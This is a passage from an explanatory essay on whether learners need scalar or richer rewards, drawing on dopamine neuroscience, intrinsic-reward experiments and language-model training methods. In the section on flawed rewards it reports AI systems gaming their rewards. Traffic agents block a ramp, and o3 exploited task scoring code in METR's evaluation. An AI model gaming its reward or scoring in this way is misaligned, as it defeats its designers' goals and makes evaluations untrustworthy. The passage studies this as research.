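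This is close to the test with food and water, and it is a problem for the theory that dopamine signals only errors in value. It is simpler to suppose that the rats predicted the flavour as well as how good it would be than to explain the result by giving each flavour its own reward. Surprises might also be rewarding in themselves, in which case a single reward could include a novelty bonus that would be the same for any surprising flavour. *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* (Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues, 2019) provides evidence against this, because the pattern of activity across a group of neurons contained information about which outcome was unexpected.

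Blocking experiments have given mixed results on this question. In some, replacing one outcome with another of similar value causes no new learning, as expected if all outcomes share one scale. In others, according to Dudhabhate and Costa, changing the sensory properties of the reward is enough to make the animal learn about the added cue. Perhaps the brain has both value prediction errors and sensory prediction errors.

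Other dopamine neurons signal errors about the animal's own actions. The Transmitter mentions such "action prediction errors" in the tail of the striatum in mice, and Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues (2025) call this signal value-free. Suppose that after a certain tone a mouse's brain predicts a left turn with a strength of 0.2. If the mouse turns left, the error is 0.8. If learning removes half of each error, the prediction rises to 0.6 after this turn and 0.8 after the next. The mouse forms a habit of turning left whether or not it gets water, so another system that learns from reward must first get it to repeat the right action.

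The three explanations apply only to errors about reward, so they do not account for errors about flavours and actions. Those errors are good evidence that the brain has several training signals of the kind Marblestone, Wayne and Kording proposed.

Some dopamine activity may not be a training signal. In *Reward prediction error does not explain movement selectivity in DMS-projecting dopamine neurons*, Lee, Mattar and colleagues studied mouse dopamine neurons that respond to the side the animal chooses. They tested whether these responses could be prediction errors for the chosen action, and concluded that the direction of the movement explained them better. If dopamine both affects movement and causes learning, the striatum needs some way to separate the two effects. Acetylcholine may help, because its level in the striatum often dips at the moment of a reward or a cue, and dopamine may change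 synapses mainly during these dips.

### Possible signals for separate rewards

The best candidate for a separate reward in mammals is a signal about threats. According to The Transmitter, some dopamine neurons that project to the tail of the striatum respond to threats but not rewards, and help mice learn what to avoid. *Population imaging of internal state circuits relevant to psychiatric disease*, a 2025 review, describes another pathway, from the ventral tegmental area to the prefrontal cortex. This pathway signals whether something is good or bad, more often bad, rather than a prediction error.

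A scalar reward can be negative, so a special pathway for bad events does not prove that there are two rewards. The difference is whether good and bad events cancel out before the animal learns from them. Suppose a mouse finds food worth 5 points in a place where it also gets a fright worth −5. With a scalar reward, the total is 0 and the mouse learns nothing about the place. With separate signals, it learns that the place has food and is dangerous, so it can go back when it is hungry enough. Neurons that ignore rewards cannot be signalling the total, so this evidence favours the first explanation. The mouse still has to weigh food against danger when it decides where to go.

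Hamidi and Deacon also cite research from 2025 on independent pathways that bring rewards from inside the body to the dopamine system. If these pathways meet at the same dopamine neurons, their signals could add up, as the needs do in the homeostatic model of reward. To establish that the rewards are separate, researchers would need to show that the signals stay apart after they reach the dopamine neurons.

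The evidence from fruit flies is stronger. A fly has roughly 20 types of dopamine neuron that project to the mushroom body, the part of its brain that stores learned associations. Each type supplies only one or a few of the mushroom body's compartments, so dopamine can change the synapses in one compartment without affecting the rest. Some types respond to rewards and others to punishments. *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center*, a 2021 paper, points out that dopamine neurons in mammals also differ in what they respond to, often according to the part of the striatum they project to.

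The same paper shows that this variety should be interpreted cautiously, because separate compartments can coexist with a shared error. In its model, an algorithm found patterns of dopamine activity that let a simulated fly learn a set of tasks. The dopamine neurons came to respond to many different things, but a reward prediction error appeared in their combined activity, even though no single neuron had been assigned to compute it. The fly also shows that an animal can have many separate teaching signals without having a large brain.

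### A rival account of dopamine

A more basic dispute is whether dopamine signals prediction errors at all. In 2022, Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed that dopamine signals that something important has just happened and that the animal should look back for the cause. In temporal-difference learning, the animal instead keeps predicting forwards from each moment to the next. Namboodiri told The Transmitter that no animal could track the time since every event that might turn out to predict a reward.

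The group compared the two theories in 11 experiments and reported that theirs predicted dopamine release better in every one. For instance, when mice repeatedly got sugar that they could not predict, their dopamine response grew, as the group's model implied, whereas the standard model implied that it would shrink.

Defenders reply that the experiments refute only one version of the standard theory. Joe Paton told The Transmitter that his group had run the same tests and could explain most of the data with other versions. Namboodiri accepted the point, but objected that no single version explains all the known results, and that a theory with enough versions could fit any data. For example, in 2013 researchers found that dopamine climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, when there should be no prediction error. Dudhabhate and Costa note that the theory can account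 for this if value rises more and more steeply near the goal. This adjustment is simple, but theorists made it after seeing the result.

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, ran a sharper test. They measured dopamine in the ventral striatum of mice that had learned that a smell predicted water, and then added extra water at other times. A simple backward-looking score illustrates the reasoning. It is the percentage of rewards that the smell preceded, minus the percentage of all moments at which the smell comes. If the smell comes at 10 per cent of all moments and preceded every reward, its score is 100 − 10 = 90. If half the rewards now come without the smell, the score falls to 50 − 10 = 40, whether or not a second smell announces the extra water.

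The mice did not show this pattern. Their dopamine response to the first smell fell when the extra water came unannounced, but not when a second smell announced it. Qian and colleagues report that Jeong and Namboodiri's full model, which is more elaborate than this score, does not explain the result either. Temporal-difference learning can explain it, because if water may come unannounced at any moment, waiting becomes more valuable and the first smell is a smaller improvement.

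This explanation works only with suitable assumptions about how the mouse represents the time between smells, and Namboodiri objects to that flexibility. But the assumptions were not arbitrary, because artificial networks that Qian and colleagues trained by temporal-difference learning developed similar representations on their own. A commentary, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), concludes that the results reaffirm the standard theory against its recent challengers. Samuel Gershman and Naoshige Uchida, who co-authored the study, have long defended that theory, so a replication by its critics would be stronger evidence.

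Even the theory's defenders no longer hold it in its 1997 form. Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Dopamine through Prediction Errors and Beyond*, call that form "probably too simple", but argue that a suitable version can explain why dopamine responds to movements and sights. Neither side questions the original recordings, and it is well established that many dopamine neurons, especially those that project to the ventral striatum, respond to unexpected rewards as the theory predicts, and that stimulating them can cause learning. The two sides disagree about what these neurons compute in more complicated situations.

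Most of this dispute has little bearing on whether reward is scalar. A signal to look back for a cause could be one number for the whole brain, and so could a signal that sets how fast the animal learns, as dopamine does in Dudman's theory. If either theory replaced the prediction error, supporters of scalar reward would lose their favourite example, but that would not make dopamine an example of vector reward.

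### Teaching signals outside the dopamine system

The cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, has long been the standard example of separate teaching signals. Each of its main output neurons, the Purkinje cells, normally receives input from one climbing fibre, which triggers a strong response. According to the usual theory, the fibre signals an error in movement and weakens the synapses that contributed to the error. For example, when an animal turns its head, some fibres become active if the image on the retina slips left, and others if it slips right. The direction of the error indicates how to correct the movement, which a reward cannot do. Some climbing fibres also respond to rewards, so the cerebellum may not learn from movement errors alone.

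Engineers correct every unit of an artificial network separately, but neuroscientists doubted that a brain could be so precise. MIT's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals* explains that researchers also had trouble knowing where to look for such corrections, because in most tasks nobody can say whether a given neuron in the cortex should become more or less active.

*Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites* (2026), by Valerio Francioni and colleagues, solved this problem by connecting a few neurons in a mouse's cortex to a computer. The experiment worked as follows:

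1. The computer used the activity of two small groups of neurons to rotate a pattern on a screen. One group turned it towards a target and the other turned it away.
2. The mouse got a reward when the pattern reached the target. The researchers therefore knew that the first group should become more active and the second less.
3. They compared the activity of each neuron's cell body with that of its distant dendrites, the branches through which it receives some of its input.
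4. The difference between the two contained signals about reward and error. These signals had opposite signs in the two groups, and they predicted how the neurons' activity changed as the mouse learned.

Francioni and colleagues then disturbed the signals with light, and the mice learned less well. This makes it much more likely that the signals cause learning rather than just accompany it.

The mouse in this experiment had one goal, but its neurons received different corrections. This resembles the network with four weights, where a single output error of 1 gave the two middle units errors of 1 and −2. The corrections were neither a vector reward nor a set of predictions about a reward. The result is the best direct evidence so far that a brain can turn one measure of success into separate instructions for individual neurons.

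The experiment does not show that the brain uses backpropagation. The signals had the right signs, but backpropagation also requires the right sizes, and a task with two groups of neurons that have equal and opposite effects can't test the sizes well. Because the researchers had chosen the neurons, the mouse's brain also had to learn which ones turned the pattern which way. It could have done this by trial and error, as the tennis player works out from a single mark what to change in her serve.

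## Whether a more capable learner needs a richer reward

Chen and Macosko's cell counts from mice could not settle whether a larger learner needs a richer reward, because nobody can enlarge a mouse's cortex while keeping its rewards the same. Researchers can vary capability and reward separately in artificial agents. Some experiments with these agents suggest that a better learner needs less help from its reward, but others suggest that it does more damage when the reward is wrong.

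### Agents that cannot plan far enough

Suppose an agent stands at the closed end of a corridor, ten steps from some food. It gets a reward of 1 for eating and nothing for anything else. If it can plan ten steps ahead, it finds the plan that leads to the food and arrives in ten moves. If it can plan only three steps ahead, every plan it considers earns nothing, so it moves back and forth at random until it happens to come within three steps of the food. That takes 56 moves on average, and the last three steps bring the total to 59.

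If the agent also gets a small reward for entering any square it has not visited recently, the three-step planner walks straight away from the wall and reaches the food in ten moves. The ten-step planner gains nothing, because it was already taking the shortest route.

The designer's goal is the same in both cases, but the agent's reward is different. Satinder Singh, who later co-wrote "Reward is enough", developed a theory of this difference with several colleagues. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, define the optimal reward function for an agent as

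r* = the r that gives the highest average F(h)

Here h is everything that happens in the life of an agent that learns from r, and F(h) is the score its designer would give that life. If evolution is the designer, F might count offspring. The designer's own goal is one of the candidates for r, so the optimal reward cannot do worse than that goal. We can only find out by experiment how much better it does, and for which agents.

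Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, varied how far ahead an agent could plan. A simulated bird looked for a worm at the ends of three short corridors, and each time it ate one, another appeared in one of the other two corridors. For every planning depth from 0 to 9, the researchers searched for the best mix of a reward for eating and a reward for novelty. The novelty reward was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place, so it was 0 for an action last taken one step ago and 0.9 for one last taken ten steps ago.

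At depth 0 the bird moved at random whatever its reward. At depth 8 or more it could always plan as far as the worm, and no mix beat a reward only for eating. Between these extremes the mix helped a great deal. In some cases a bird with the mix did at least as well as a bird that planned two steps further but was rewarded only for eating.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits never gains from a reward that differs from its designer's goal, so the possible gain shrinks as agents improve. The mixed reward was still a single number, but it was richer because it came more often and followed a more complicated rule.

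### Limits that planning does not remove

In a second experiment, the bird had no limit on how far ahead it could plan, but it could see the worm only when standing on it and could not remember which corridors it had checked.

| Bird | Worms per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Reward for eating only | 0.1 |
| Random movement | 60 |
| Best mix of eating and novelty | 745 |
| A bird that keeps track of the corridors it has checked | 1,153 |

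When rewarded only for eating, the bird did worse than chance because it kept expecting food where it had once found some, and got stuck. The best mix of rewards gave novelty almost seven times the weight of eating. But the bird in the last row did better still, so improving the learner helped more than improving its reward.

A third bird had a sensor that could not distinguish between two squares in a dark room. It kept entering the room and coming out on the same side, apparently expecting to emerge on the other. The best reward included a penalty for places where the bird's predictions kept failing, which led the bird to go around the room. It then ate 895 worms per 10,000 steps instead of 138, close to the 903 for the best route that avoided the room. The same reward raised the bird's total from 335 to 782 in a world where a fan blew it back. This is modest evidence that one fairly simple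 rule can make up for the same weakness in different environments.

The gain sometimes persisted as the learner's representation improved. Sorg and colleagues tested an agent controlling a two-jointed arm that had to swing its tip above a line, and varied how finely the agent could distinguish angles and speeds. An extra reward for height helped at every resolution except the coarsest. A finer representation did not remove the need for this reward, because the researchers measured how quickly the agent completed its first fifty attempts.

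Lack of time also mattered in an experiment by Singh and colleagues. Their agent lived for 20,000 steps in a small world with two boxes, which contained food only in the second half of its life. Of the 54,000 reward rules tested, the best made a hungry agent's reward slightly less negative when a box was half open (−0.01 instead of −0.05). This was enough for the agent to practise opening the boxes while they were empty, so it could already open them when the food arrived.

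An agent that knew in advance that food would come could have practised for that reason alone. Singh and colleagues cite the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that an animal that fully understood the world would do best with the single aim of having as many descendants as possible. Rewards for eating and sex are useful to animals that lack this understanding. So an agent can do without extra rewards if it already knows how its world works, but a large network that has just started to learn does not know this. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* notes that in practice every agent is limited in its computation, representations or data.

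### Extra rewards that leave the best policy alone

Extra rewards meant to guide a learner can teach it the wrong behaviour. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards its destination but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer gives every state a score Φ, called its potential, and adds the following to the ordinary reward at each step:

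extra reward = γΦ(next) − Φ(now)

In the corridor, the potential could be minus the number of steps to the food. Without discounting, the first step towards the food earns −9 − (−10) = 1 and a step back earns −1, so walking back and forth earns nothing overall. Three steps forward earn 3, so the three-step planner now heads for the food.

The extra rewards do not change which policy is best because they cancel out. Over two steps they add up to

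(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) = γ²Φ₂ − Φ₀

The middle state's potential cancels out. Over a long life with γ below 1, the first term on the right shrinks towards zero and leaves −Φ₀, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy therefore gets the same bonus, and their ranking doesn't change. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of added reward, except one that only rescales the original reward, can change the best policy in some environment.

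This method, called shaping, makes rewards denser without altering the goal. Its formula also helps explain why a good learner needs less of it. The shaped reward is r + γΦ(next) − Φ(now), which has the same form as the reward prediction error, with the designer's potential Φ in place of the agent's own value estimate. An agent that has learned accurate values already has the step-by-step guidance the designer would have added. According to Singh and colleagues, Eric Wiewiora proved that, for some learners, shaping is equivalent to starting with better value estimates, which experience later replaces.

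Shaping cannot repair every weakness, though. The bird that could not see its worm planned without limit, but its model of the world was false. The best policy under that model was a bad one, and shaping would have preserved it, so the bird needed a reward that changed its behaviour permanently.

### Agents with several needs

A more capable agent may also take on more objectives, which could be harder to combine in one reward. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, tested this in a grid world with four resources, one concentrated in each corner. The agent had to keep four internal levels, such as food and water, near 5 as they slowly fell. It saw the nine squares around it and acted for 30,000 steps.

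One agent had a single network and a single reward for bringing all four levels closer to their targets. The other had four networks, each rewarded for only one level, and chose moves by adding up the networks' estimates of each move's value. Each agent had about 1.09 million weights, and the researchers used the discount rate that worked best for the single-reward agent.

The single-reward agent did better the longer it spent on random exploration at the start. The four-network agent matched or beat the best single-reward agents with almost no random exploration. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each network's actions provide exploration for the others. For example, when the thirst network controls the agent, the agent goes to places the food network would not have led it to, and the food network learns from them.

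The researchers also tested the agents by fixing one level at 20 halfway through the agent's life. The four-network agent kept the other three levels steady, while the single-reward agent lost control of them and did not clearly recover. In later work by the same group, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), agents with separate learners also coped well as the number of needs increased. Hamidi and Deacon cite both papers in support of keeping objectives separate.

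However, the 2022 experiment changed the reward and the architecture together:

| | One total reward | A separate reward for each need |
|---|---|---|
| One network | Tested | Not tested |
| Four networks | Not tested | Tested |

Testing the two missing agents would show which change helped. One of them, a single network that learns a separate value for each reward, is close to what Byrnes proposed. The 2023 paper attributes the benefits to exploration and efficient representation, both of which it credits to the modular architecture. *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* also suggests that architecture itself matters. In its navigation tasks, agents with less specialised modules had less accurate internal estimates and performed worse.

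The test with the fixed level has a further problem, which follows from the formula for the single reward. This reward followed Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic model, with the drive as the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of the four deviations. A level of 20 is 15 above the target. If the deviation of one other level falls from 2 to 1 and the remaining two are on target, the reward is

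√(15⁴ + 2⁴) − √(15⁴ + 1⁴) ≈ 0.03

Before the researchers fixed the level, the same improvement could have earned √(2⁴) − √(1⁴) = 3. Fixing it removed almost all of the reward for looking after the other needs, while the separate networks still received 3. A plain sum of squared deviations is also a single number, and it would have kept the reward at 3. The failure may therefore be due more to this way of combining needs than to scalar rewards.

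Neither paper shows that more capable learners need separate rewards. The number of needs increased in the 2023 paper, which makes the task harder but doesn't make the learner more capable. Greater capacity could even make separate rewards less necessary. Govoni, Bartashevich and colleagues (2026) note in *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* that a network's ability to keep independent modules for different objectives depends partly on its capacity. A large enough network might separate its needs without four built-in parts.

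### Better learners and flawed rewards

Some of the reward rules in the box experiment made the agent open boxes more often than the best rule did, but left it too busy to eat. These rewards were misspecified, meaning that an agent can increase them without achieving what its designer wanted. A poor learner may never discover how to exploit such a reward, so improving the learner can make the result worse.

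In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt gave agents flawed rewards in four simulated environments and varied the agents' capability, for example by changing network size or training time. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward but did worse by the correct measure. In one simulation, the agent controlled some of the cars where a ramp joined a motorway, and its reward was the average speed of traffic. Smaller networks learned to merge, while larger ones learned to block the ramp, which kept the motorway fast but left the cars on the ramp standing still. In some cases the harmful behaviour appeared suddenly once a network passed a certain size.

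*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, gives a more mixed answer for language models. They used one large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised language models against the imitations. The imitation's score kept rising, while the score from the original model rose at first and then fell. When they generated many answers and picked the one that the imitation scored highest, the original's score approximately followed

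score = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the choice has moved the answers from what the language model would normally write. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the score peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and is back to zero when d is 10. Halving β doubles both the height of the peak and the distance at which it comes. Larger reward models, and those with more training data, generally allowed more optimisation before the score fell.

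The size of the language model made less difference. A model with 6 billion weights started from a higher score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at about the same distance. The gap between the imitation's score and the original's was also similar, so the larger model was no better at exploiting the reward for a given amount of optimisation. This is consistent with the traffic result, because a more capable agent can find strategies that a smaller one never reaches. But size alone predicted exploitation poorly across the two sizes compared.

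How often a model exploits its reward also depends on its opportunity to do so. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's model o3 exploited the scoring in about 30 per cent of its attempts at one set of research tasks, but in under 1 per cent of its attempts at a broader set of software tasks. Both figures are for the same model, so a difference in capability cannot explain the gap. METR suggested that o3 exploited the scoring more often in the research tasks because it could see the code that computed its score.

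### More accurate rewards or more rewards

The remedy for the cars on the ramp was to replace average speed with average travel time, which counts the cars that are standing still. Both measures are scalars. Measuring the wrong thing more often would not help. Extra rewards along the way, including rewards for the separate steps of an answer, can also contain errors.

An accurate reward may still need a more elaborate rule and several measurements, such as cleanliness and noise for the kitchen robot. The expressivity results identify some goals that no scalar reward can capture, but rewards are usually misspecified through more ordinary mistakes, such as leaving out breakages.

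Several rewards can be harder to exploit than one if they have different flaws and the agent has to satisfy all of them. Suppose two checks each accept 10 per cent of bad plans, and their mistakes are independent. Both would accept only 1 per cent of bad plans. But if both checks rely on how a plan looks to the same hurried judge, they may accept the same 10 per cent, making the second check redundant.

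Even independent checks give limited protection against a good optimiser. An agent that considers ten bad plans will probably find none that passes both checks, but one that considers a thousand will find about ten. A more capable agent therefore needs checks with fewer errors, or additional checks with different errors.

How the designer combines the rewards also matters. Suppose an honest plan scores 7 on each of three measures, and a dishonest plan scores 30 on one of them by exploiting a flaw and 0 on the others. The dishonest plan wins 30 to 21 if the designer adds up the scores, but loses 7 to 0 if the designer uses only the lowest score. Adding a reward to a sum can therefore make exploitation easier, because the agent needs to find only one serious flaw. The lowest score, like the smaller of the food and water totals, is still a single number.

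### The same bonus for three agents

The bonus for visiting new squares can help a weak planner and mislead a strong one. Suppose the food is still ten steps down the corridor, but the agent now starts at a junction with a circular path of six squares. Eating earns 1 and ends the trip, the discount rate is 0.9, and entering any square that the agent has not visited in its last five moves earns a bonus of 0.2. The two options are then worth:

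| Steps the agent plans ahead | Going round the circle | Walking to the food | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.54 | Chooses at random, and sooner or later takes the corridor |
| 10 | 1.30 | 1.69 | Walks to the food |
| No limit | 2.00 | 1.69 | Goes round the circle forever |

The three-step planner needs the bonus because without it the agent would wander at random. The ten-step planner would have found the food without it. The planner without limits maximises this reward best, but it is the only one that never eats. The reward's designer could have avoided this by choosing a bonus below about 0.11, or by using a potential, which would have given circling no advantage.

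When an agent becomes more capable, its designer can therefore often remove rewards that only guide it toward the goal, and may have to remove them. The reward for the goal itself needs more careful design, because a more capable agent is more likely to find any flaw in it.

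## What the training of language models shows

Most of the agents in those experiments were small. Language models are the largest learners on which researchers have compared training signals, but their reward training begins only after they have learned a great deal in another way.

### Prediction first, reward later

*On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, divides the training of a language model into three stages. In pre-training, the model learns language, basic reasoning and general knowledge, mostly by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text. Mid-training adds knowledge of a particular field, such as medicine. Post-training brings out particular behaviour, such as following instructions or working through mathematics problems. Developers usually use reward only in this last stage.

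The Chinese company DeepSeek pre-trained its model DeepSeek-V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then trained that model further, using only reward, to produce R1-Zero. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), this took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts at every question, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. The model had therefore been pre-trained on nearly 2.8 million tokens for each reward it later received. Experiments on such models compare signals for a learner already trained on a large amount of text, so they provide little evidence about learning from reward alone.

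### A reward for right answers

R1-Zero's reward has two equally weighted parts. One depends on whether the final answer is right, and the other on whether the model has put its reasoning between the required markers. A program checks the answer to a mathematics problem against the known solution, and runs the answer to a programming problem on test cases. The reward does not depend on how the model reached its answer.

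A method called GRPO turns these rewards into adjustments:

1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question, and the program scores them.
2. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary.
3. Training makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely.

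Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and all have the correct format. Without the format reward, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same number, even if the model made only one mistake. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all get 0, and the model learns nothing from the question.

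This was enough to raise R1-Zero's average score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports that the model gave increasingly long answers, and more often checked its work and tried alternative approaches. DeepSeek did not reward these habits separately. It also left out human examples of reasoning, because it suspected they would keep the model from finding better methods.

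As with AlphaZero, a single reward for the outcome produced several skills. But AlphaZero started from random weights, while R1-Zero had already been pre-trained on a large amount of mathematics and code. Its pre-training data also included web pages with some answers written by other AI models. The reward may therefore have taught R1-Zero to use patterns it had already learned from text, rather than to develop new ones.

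R1-Zero's answers were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the final model, R1, DeepSeek added training on written examples, a reward for keeping to one language, and reward models for helpfulness and safety. It combined the rewards into one number. In the last stage of training, the score on AlpacaEval, a test of how well a model's answers suit users, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, while the AIME score rose only from 78.1 to 79.8. This fits Byrnes's view that an elaborate reward mainly changes what a system tries to do. The support is weak, though, because earlier stages had already trained the model heavily on mathematics, which left less room for improvement there.

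### Rewards for separate steps

An outcome reward is based only on the final answer, while a process reward is based on the steps that led to it. If a solution goes wrong at the seventh of ten steps, an outcome reward counts against all ten, but a process reward can give credit for the first six. Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023) published early work on process rewards for language models, and Thinking Machines cites Lightman's results as evidence that process rewards make learning more efficient.

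DeepSeek tried process rewards and dropped them for three reasons. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, checking whether a step is right is difficult, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels take too much work. Third, the model being trained tends to exploit a reward model that judges its steps, and retraining the reward model takes extra computation. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that process rewards were still good for ranking finished answers, but that their benefits in large-scale training did not justify the extra computation. It gives no scores for this comparison, and it cautions that these failures don't mean process rewards cannot work.

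The third reason applies to learned judges in general. DeepSeek also avoided reward models for final answers to reasoning problems, because it had seen models exploit them. The second and third reasons would matter much less in a formal proof, where a program can check every line exactly. A process reward could still mislead there, because a line can be valid without bringing the proof closer to completion.

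### New abilities or better selection

R1-Zero's rise on the AIME could mean that reward gave it new abilities, or that it learned to use old ones more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to tell these apart by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. A simple example shows why the number of attempts matters:

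| | Before reward training | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 5% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 5% | 0% |
| Average share solved in one attempt | 5% | 45% |
| Average share solved in 100 attempts | 99% | 50% |

The trained model does far better with one attempt. With a hundred attempts, the original model almost always solves both problems, but the trained model never solves B.

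Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one mathematics test, a model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its reward-trained version when both had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the difference. The researchers read the reasoning behind the right answers to the hardest problems in another test. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the original model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. In programming, passing every test by luck is nearly impossible.

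One study concluded that current reward training makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but can narrow the range of problems they can solve. Distillation, in which one model learns from another's output, did add new ways of reasoning.

The finding matters less to a user who wants one good answer and cannot check 128 of them. The finding also concerns the training methods used at the time. Yue and colleagues call for longer training, better exploration and tasks in which the model interacts with its environment over many turns. They also accept that reinforcement learners have discovered new strategies in games.

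*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite, that reward can take a model beyond its original abilities if the training follows a curriculum, usually from easier tasks to harder ones. This could happen when a problem requires two skills. Suppose the original model uses each skill once in a thousand attempts. If the two are independent, it will use both about once in a million. Training on easier problems that need only one skill might raise each to one attempt in two, and the combination to one in four. The model would then solve a problem it had almost never solved before, although it had both skills from the start.

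As Yue and colleagues point out, even a model that chose its words at random would eventually produce a correct solution, so their comparison makes sense only for realistic numbers of attempts. The difference between adding abilities and selecting them is therefore partly a matter of degree.

### How many weights a reward has to change

If reward mostly refines what a model can already do, it may need to change very little of the network. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, by John Schulman and colleagues (2025), tested this with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. LoRA freezes the original weights and adds a correction built from far fewer numbers. For a grid of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, the smallest version, rank 1, trains one column and one row of 4,000 numbers each. Multiplying the column by the row gives a correction for each of the 16 million weights, but the corrections can't vary independently.

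When the models learned mathematics from a reward for right answers, training at rank 1 worked as well as training all the weights. The researchers tried a range of learning rates for each version, so a poor choice of rate probably doesn't explain the result. But in supervised training on large sets of examples, the smaller versions fell behind once they ran out of capacity.

This may be because the reward supplies so little information. In one experiment, a model with 8 billion weights made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems. If each attempt provides at most one bit, the reward supplied no more than about 320,000 bits. The rank-1 version had about 3 million adjustable numbers, nearly ten for every bit. Thinking Machines predicts that LoRA could also reproduce R1-Zero's results, since R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts supplied at most 5.3 million bits by the same count, but this prediction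 has not been tested.

This is good evidence against the idea that a large network needs a rich reward simply because it has many connections. Pre-training had already set nearly all of them, and a few hundred thousand bits were enough to improve how the model used them.

### Rubrics

For tasks whose answers a program can't check, *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) uses a list of weighted criteria for each question. For a question about a medicine, correct advice might count for 5 points, a warning about side effects for 3, and plain language for 2. An answer that gives correct advice in plain language but omits the warning would earn 7 out of 10. A right-or-wrong reward is the special case of a rubric with one criterion.

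The rubric reward is a weighted sum, so it is still one number, but it is richer because it contains more information and comes from a more elaborate rule. Rubrics can also help when a question has a right answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes one experiment in which combining right-or-wrong rewards for some questions with rubrics for others worked better than using either alone. Another experiment used rubrics to penalise faulty reasoning that still reached the right answer. A fair comparison has to include the grader's computation, since another language model often has to read each answer and apply the criteria.

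Rubrics also bring back the problem that made DeepSeek avoid reward models. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that a language model works well as a judge when it compares a short answer with a known solution, but less well for long or open-ended writing. DeepSeek trained R1 with a reward model for users' preferences only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because R1 might have learned to exploit the reward model with more training.

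### Written feedback

*GEPA* (2025) tests a method in which a language model writes about its attempts at a task, draws general rules from what went right and wrong, and uses them to improve its prompt.

Across six tasks, this method beat GRPO by 6 per cent on average and by up to 20 per cent, with up to 35 times fewer attempts. That matters most where attempts are expensive, as in laboratory work. Computation may not fall by as much as the number of attempts, because the model also has to write and read its reflections. The two methods also differ in both the signal they use and what they adjust. GRPO adjusts a model's weights using a number, while *GEPA* adjusts its instructions using text. Some of the gain may come from adjusting instructions, since a few good sentences can change a model's behaviour at once, whatever signal led to them.

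### A score for every token

On-policy distillation gives a model, the student, far more detailed feedback. In ordinary distillation, the student imitates a teacher's answers, so it sees few of the situations that its own mistakes would lead to. Thinking Machines compares this to a beginner who watches a grandmaster play but rarely reaches the same positions. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer, and the teacher, usually a stronger model, scores each token:

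score = log(teacher's probability for the token) − log(student's probability for the token)

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the score is about −2.1, and training makes the token less likely. If the two probabilities are equal, the score is 0.

In one example, a student model treated a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and did not account for melting. The tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning got the lowest scores. The final answer was also wrong but got no penalty, because it followed from what the model had already written. With an outcome reward, the score for the whole response would have depended only on that final answer.

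The Qwen developers compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning from a similar starting point. Reinforcement learning scored 67.6 per cent on the AIME after 17,920 hours of processor time, while distillation scored 74.4 per cent after 1,800 hours. The 1,800 hours do not include training the teacher.

Thinking Machines ran a cleaner test. It trained a model with 8 billion weights by reinforcement learning, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The copy reached the same level of skill in fewer than 10 training steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning, and used 50 to 100 times less computation. Since the network was also the same, the saving clearly came from the detailed signal. But the first model had to discover its strategy from a scalar reward before it could teach the second, and the saving does not count the computation this took. The article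 compares this to scientific research, in which a result that took years to find may take an afternoon to explain.

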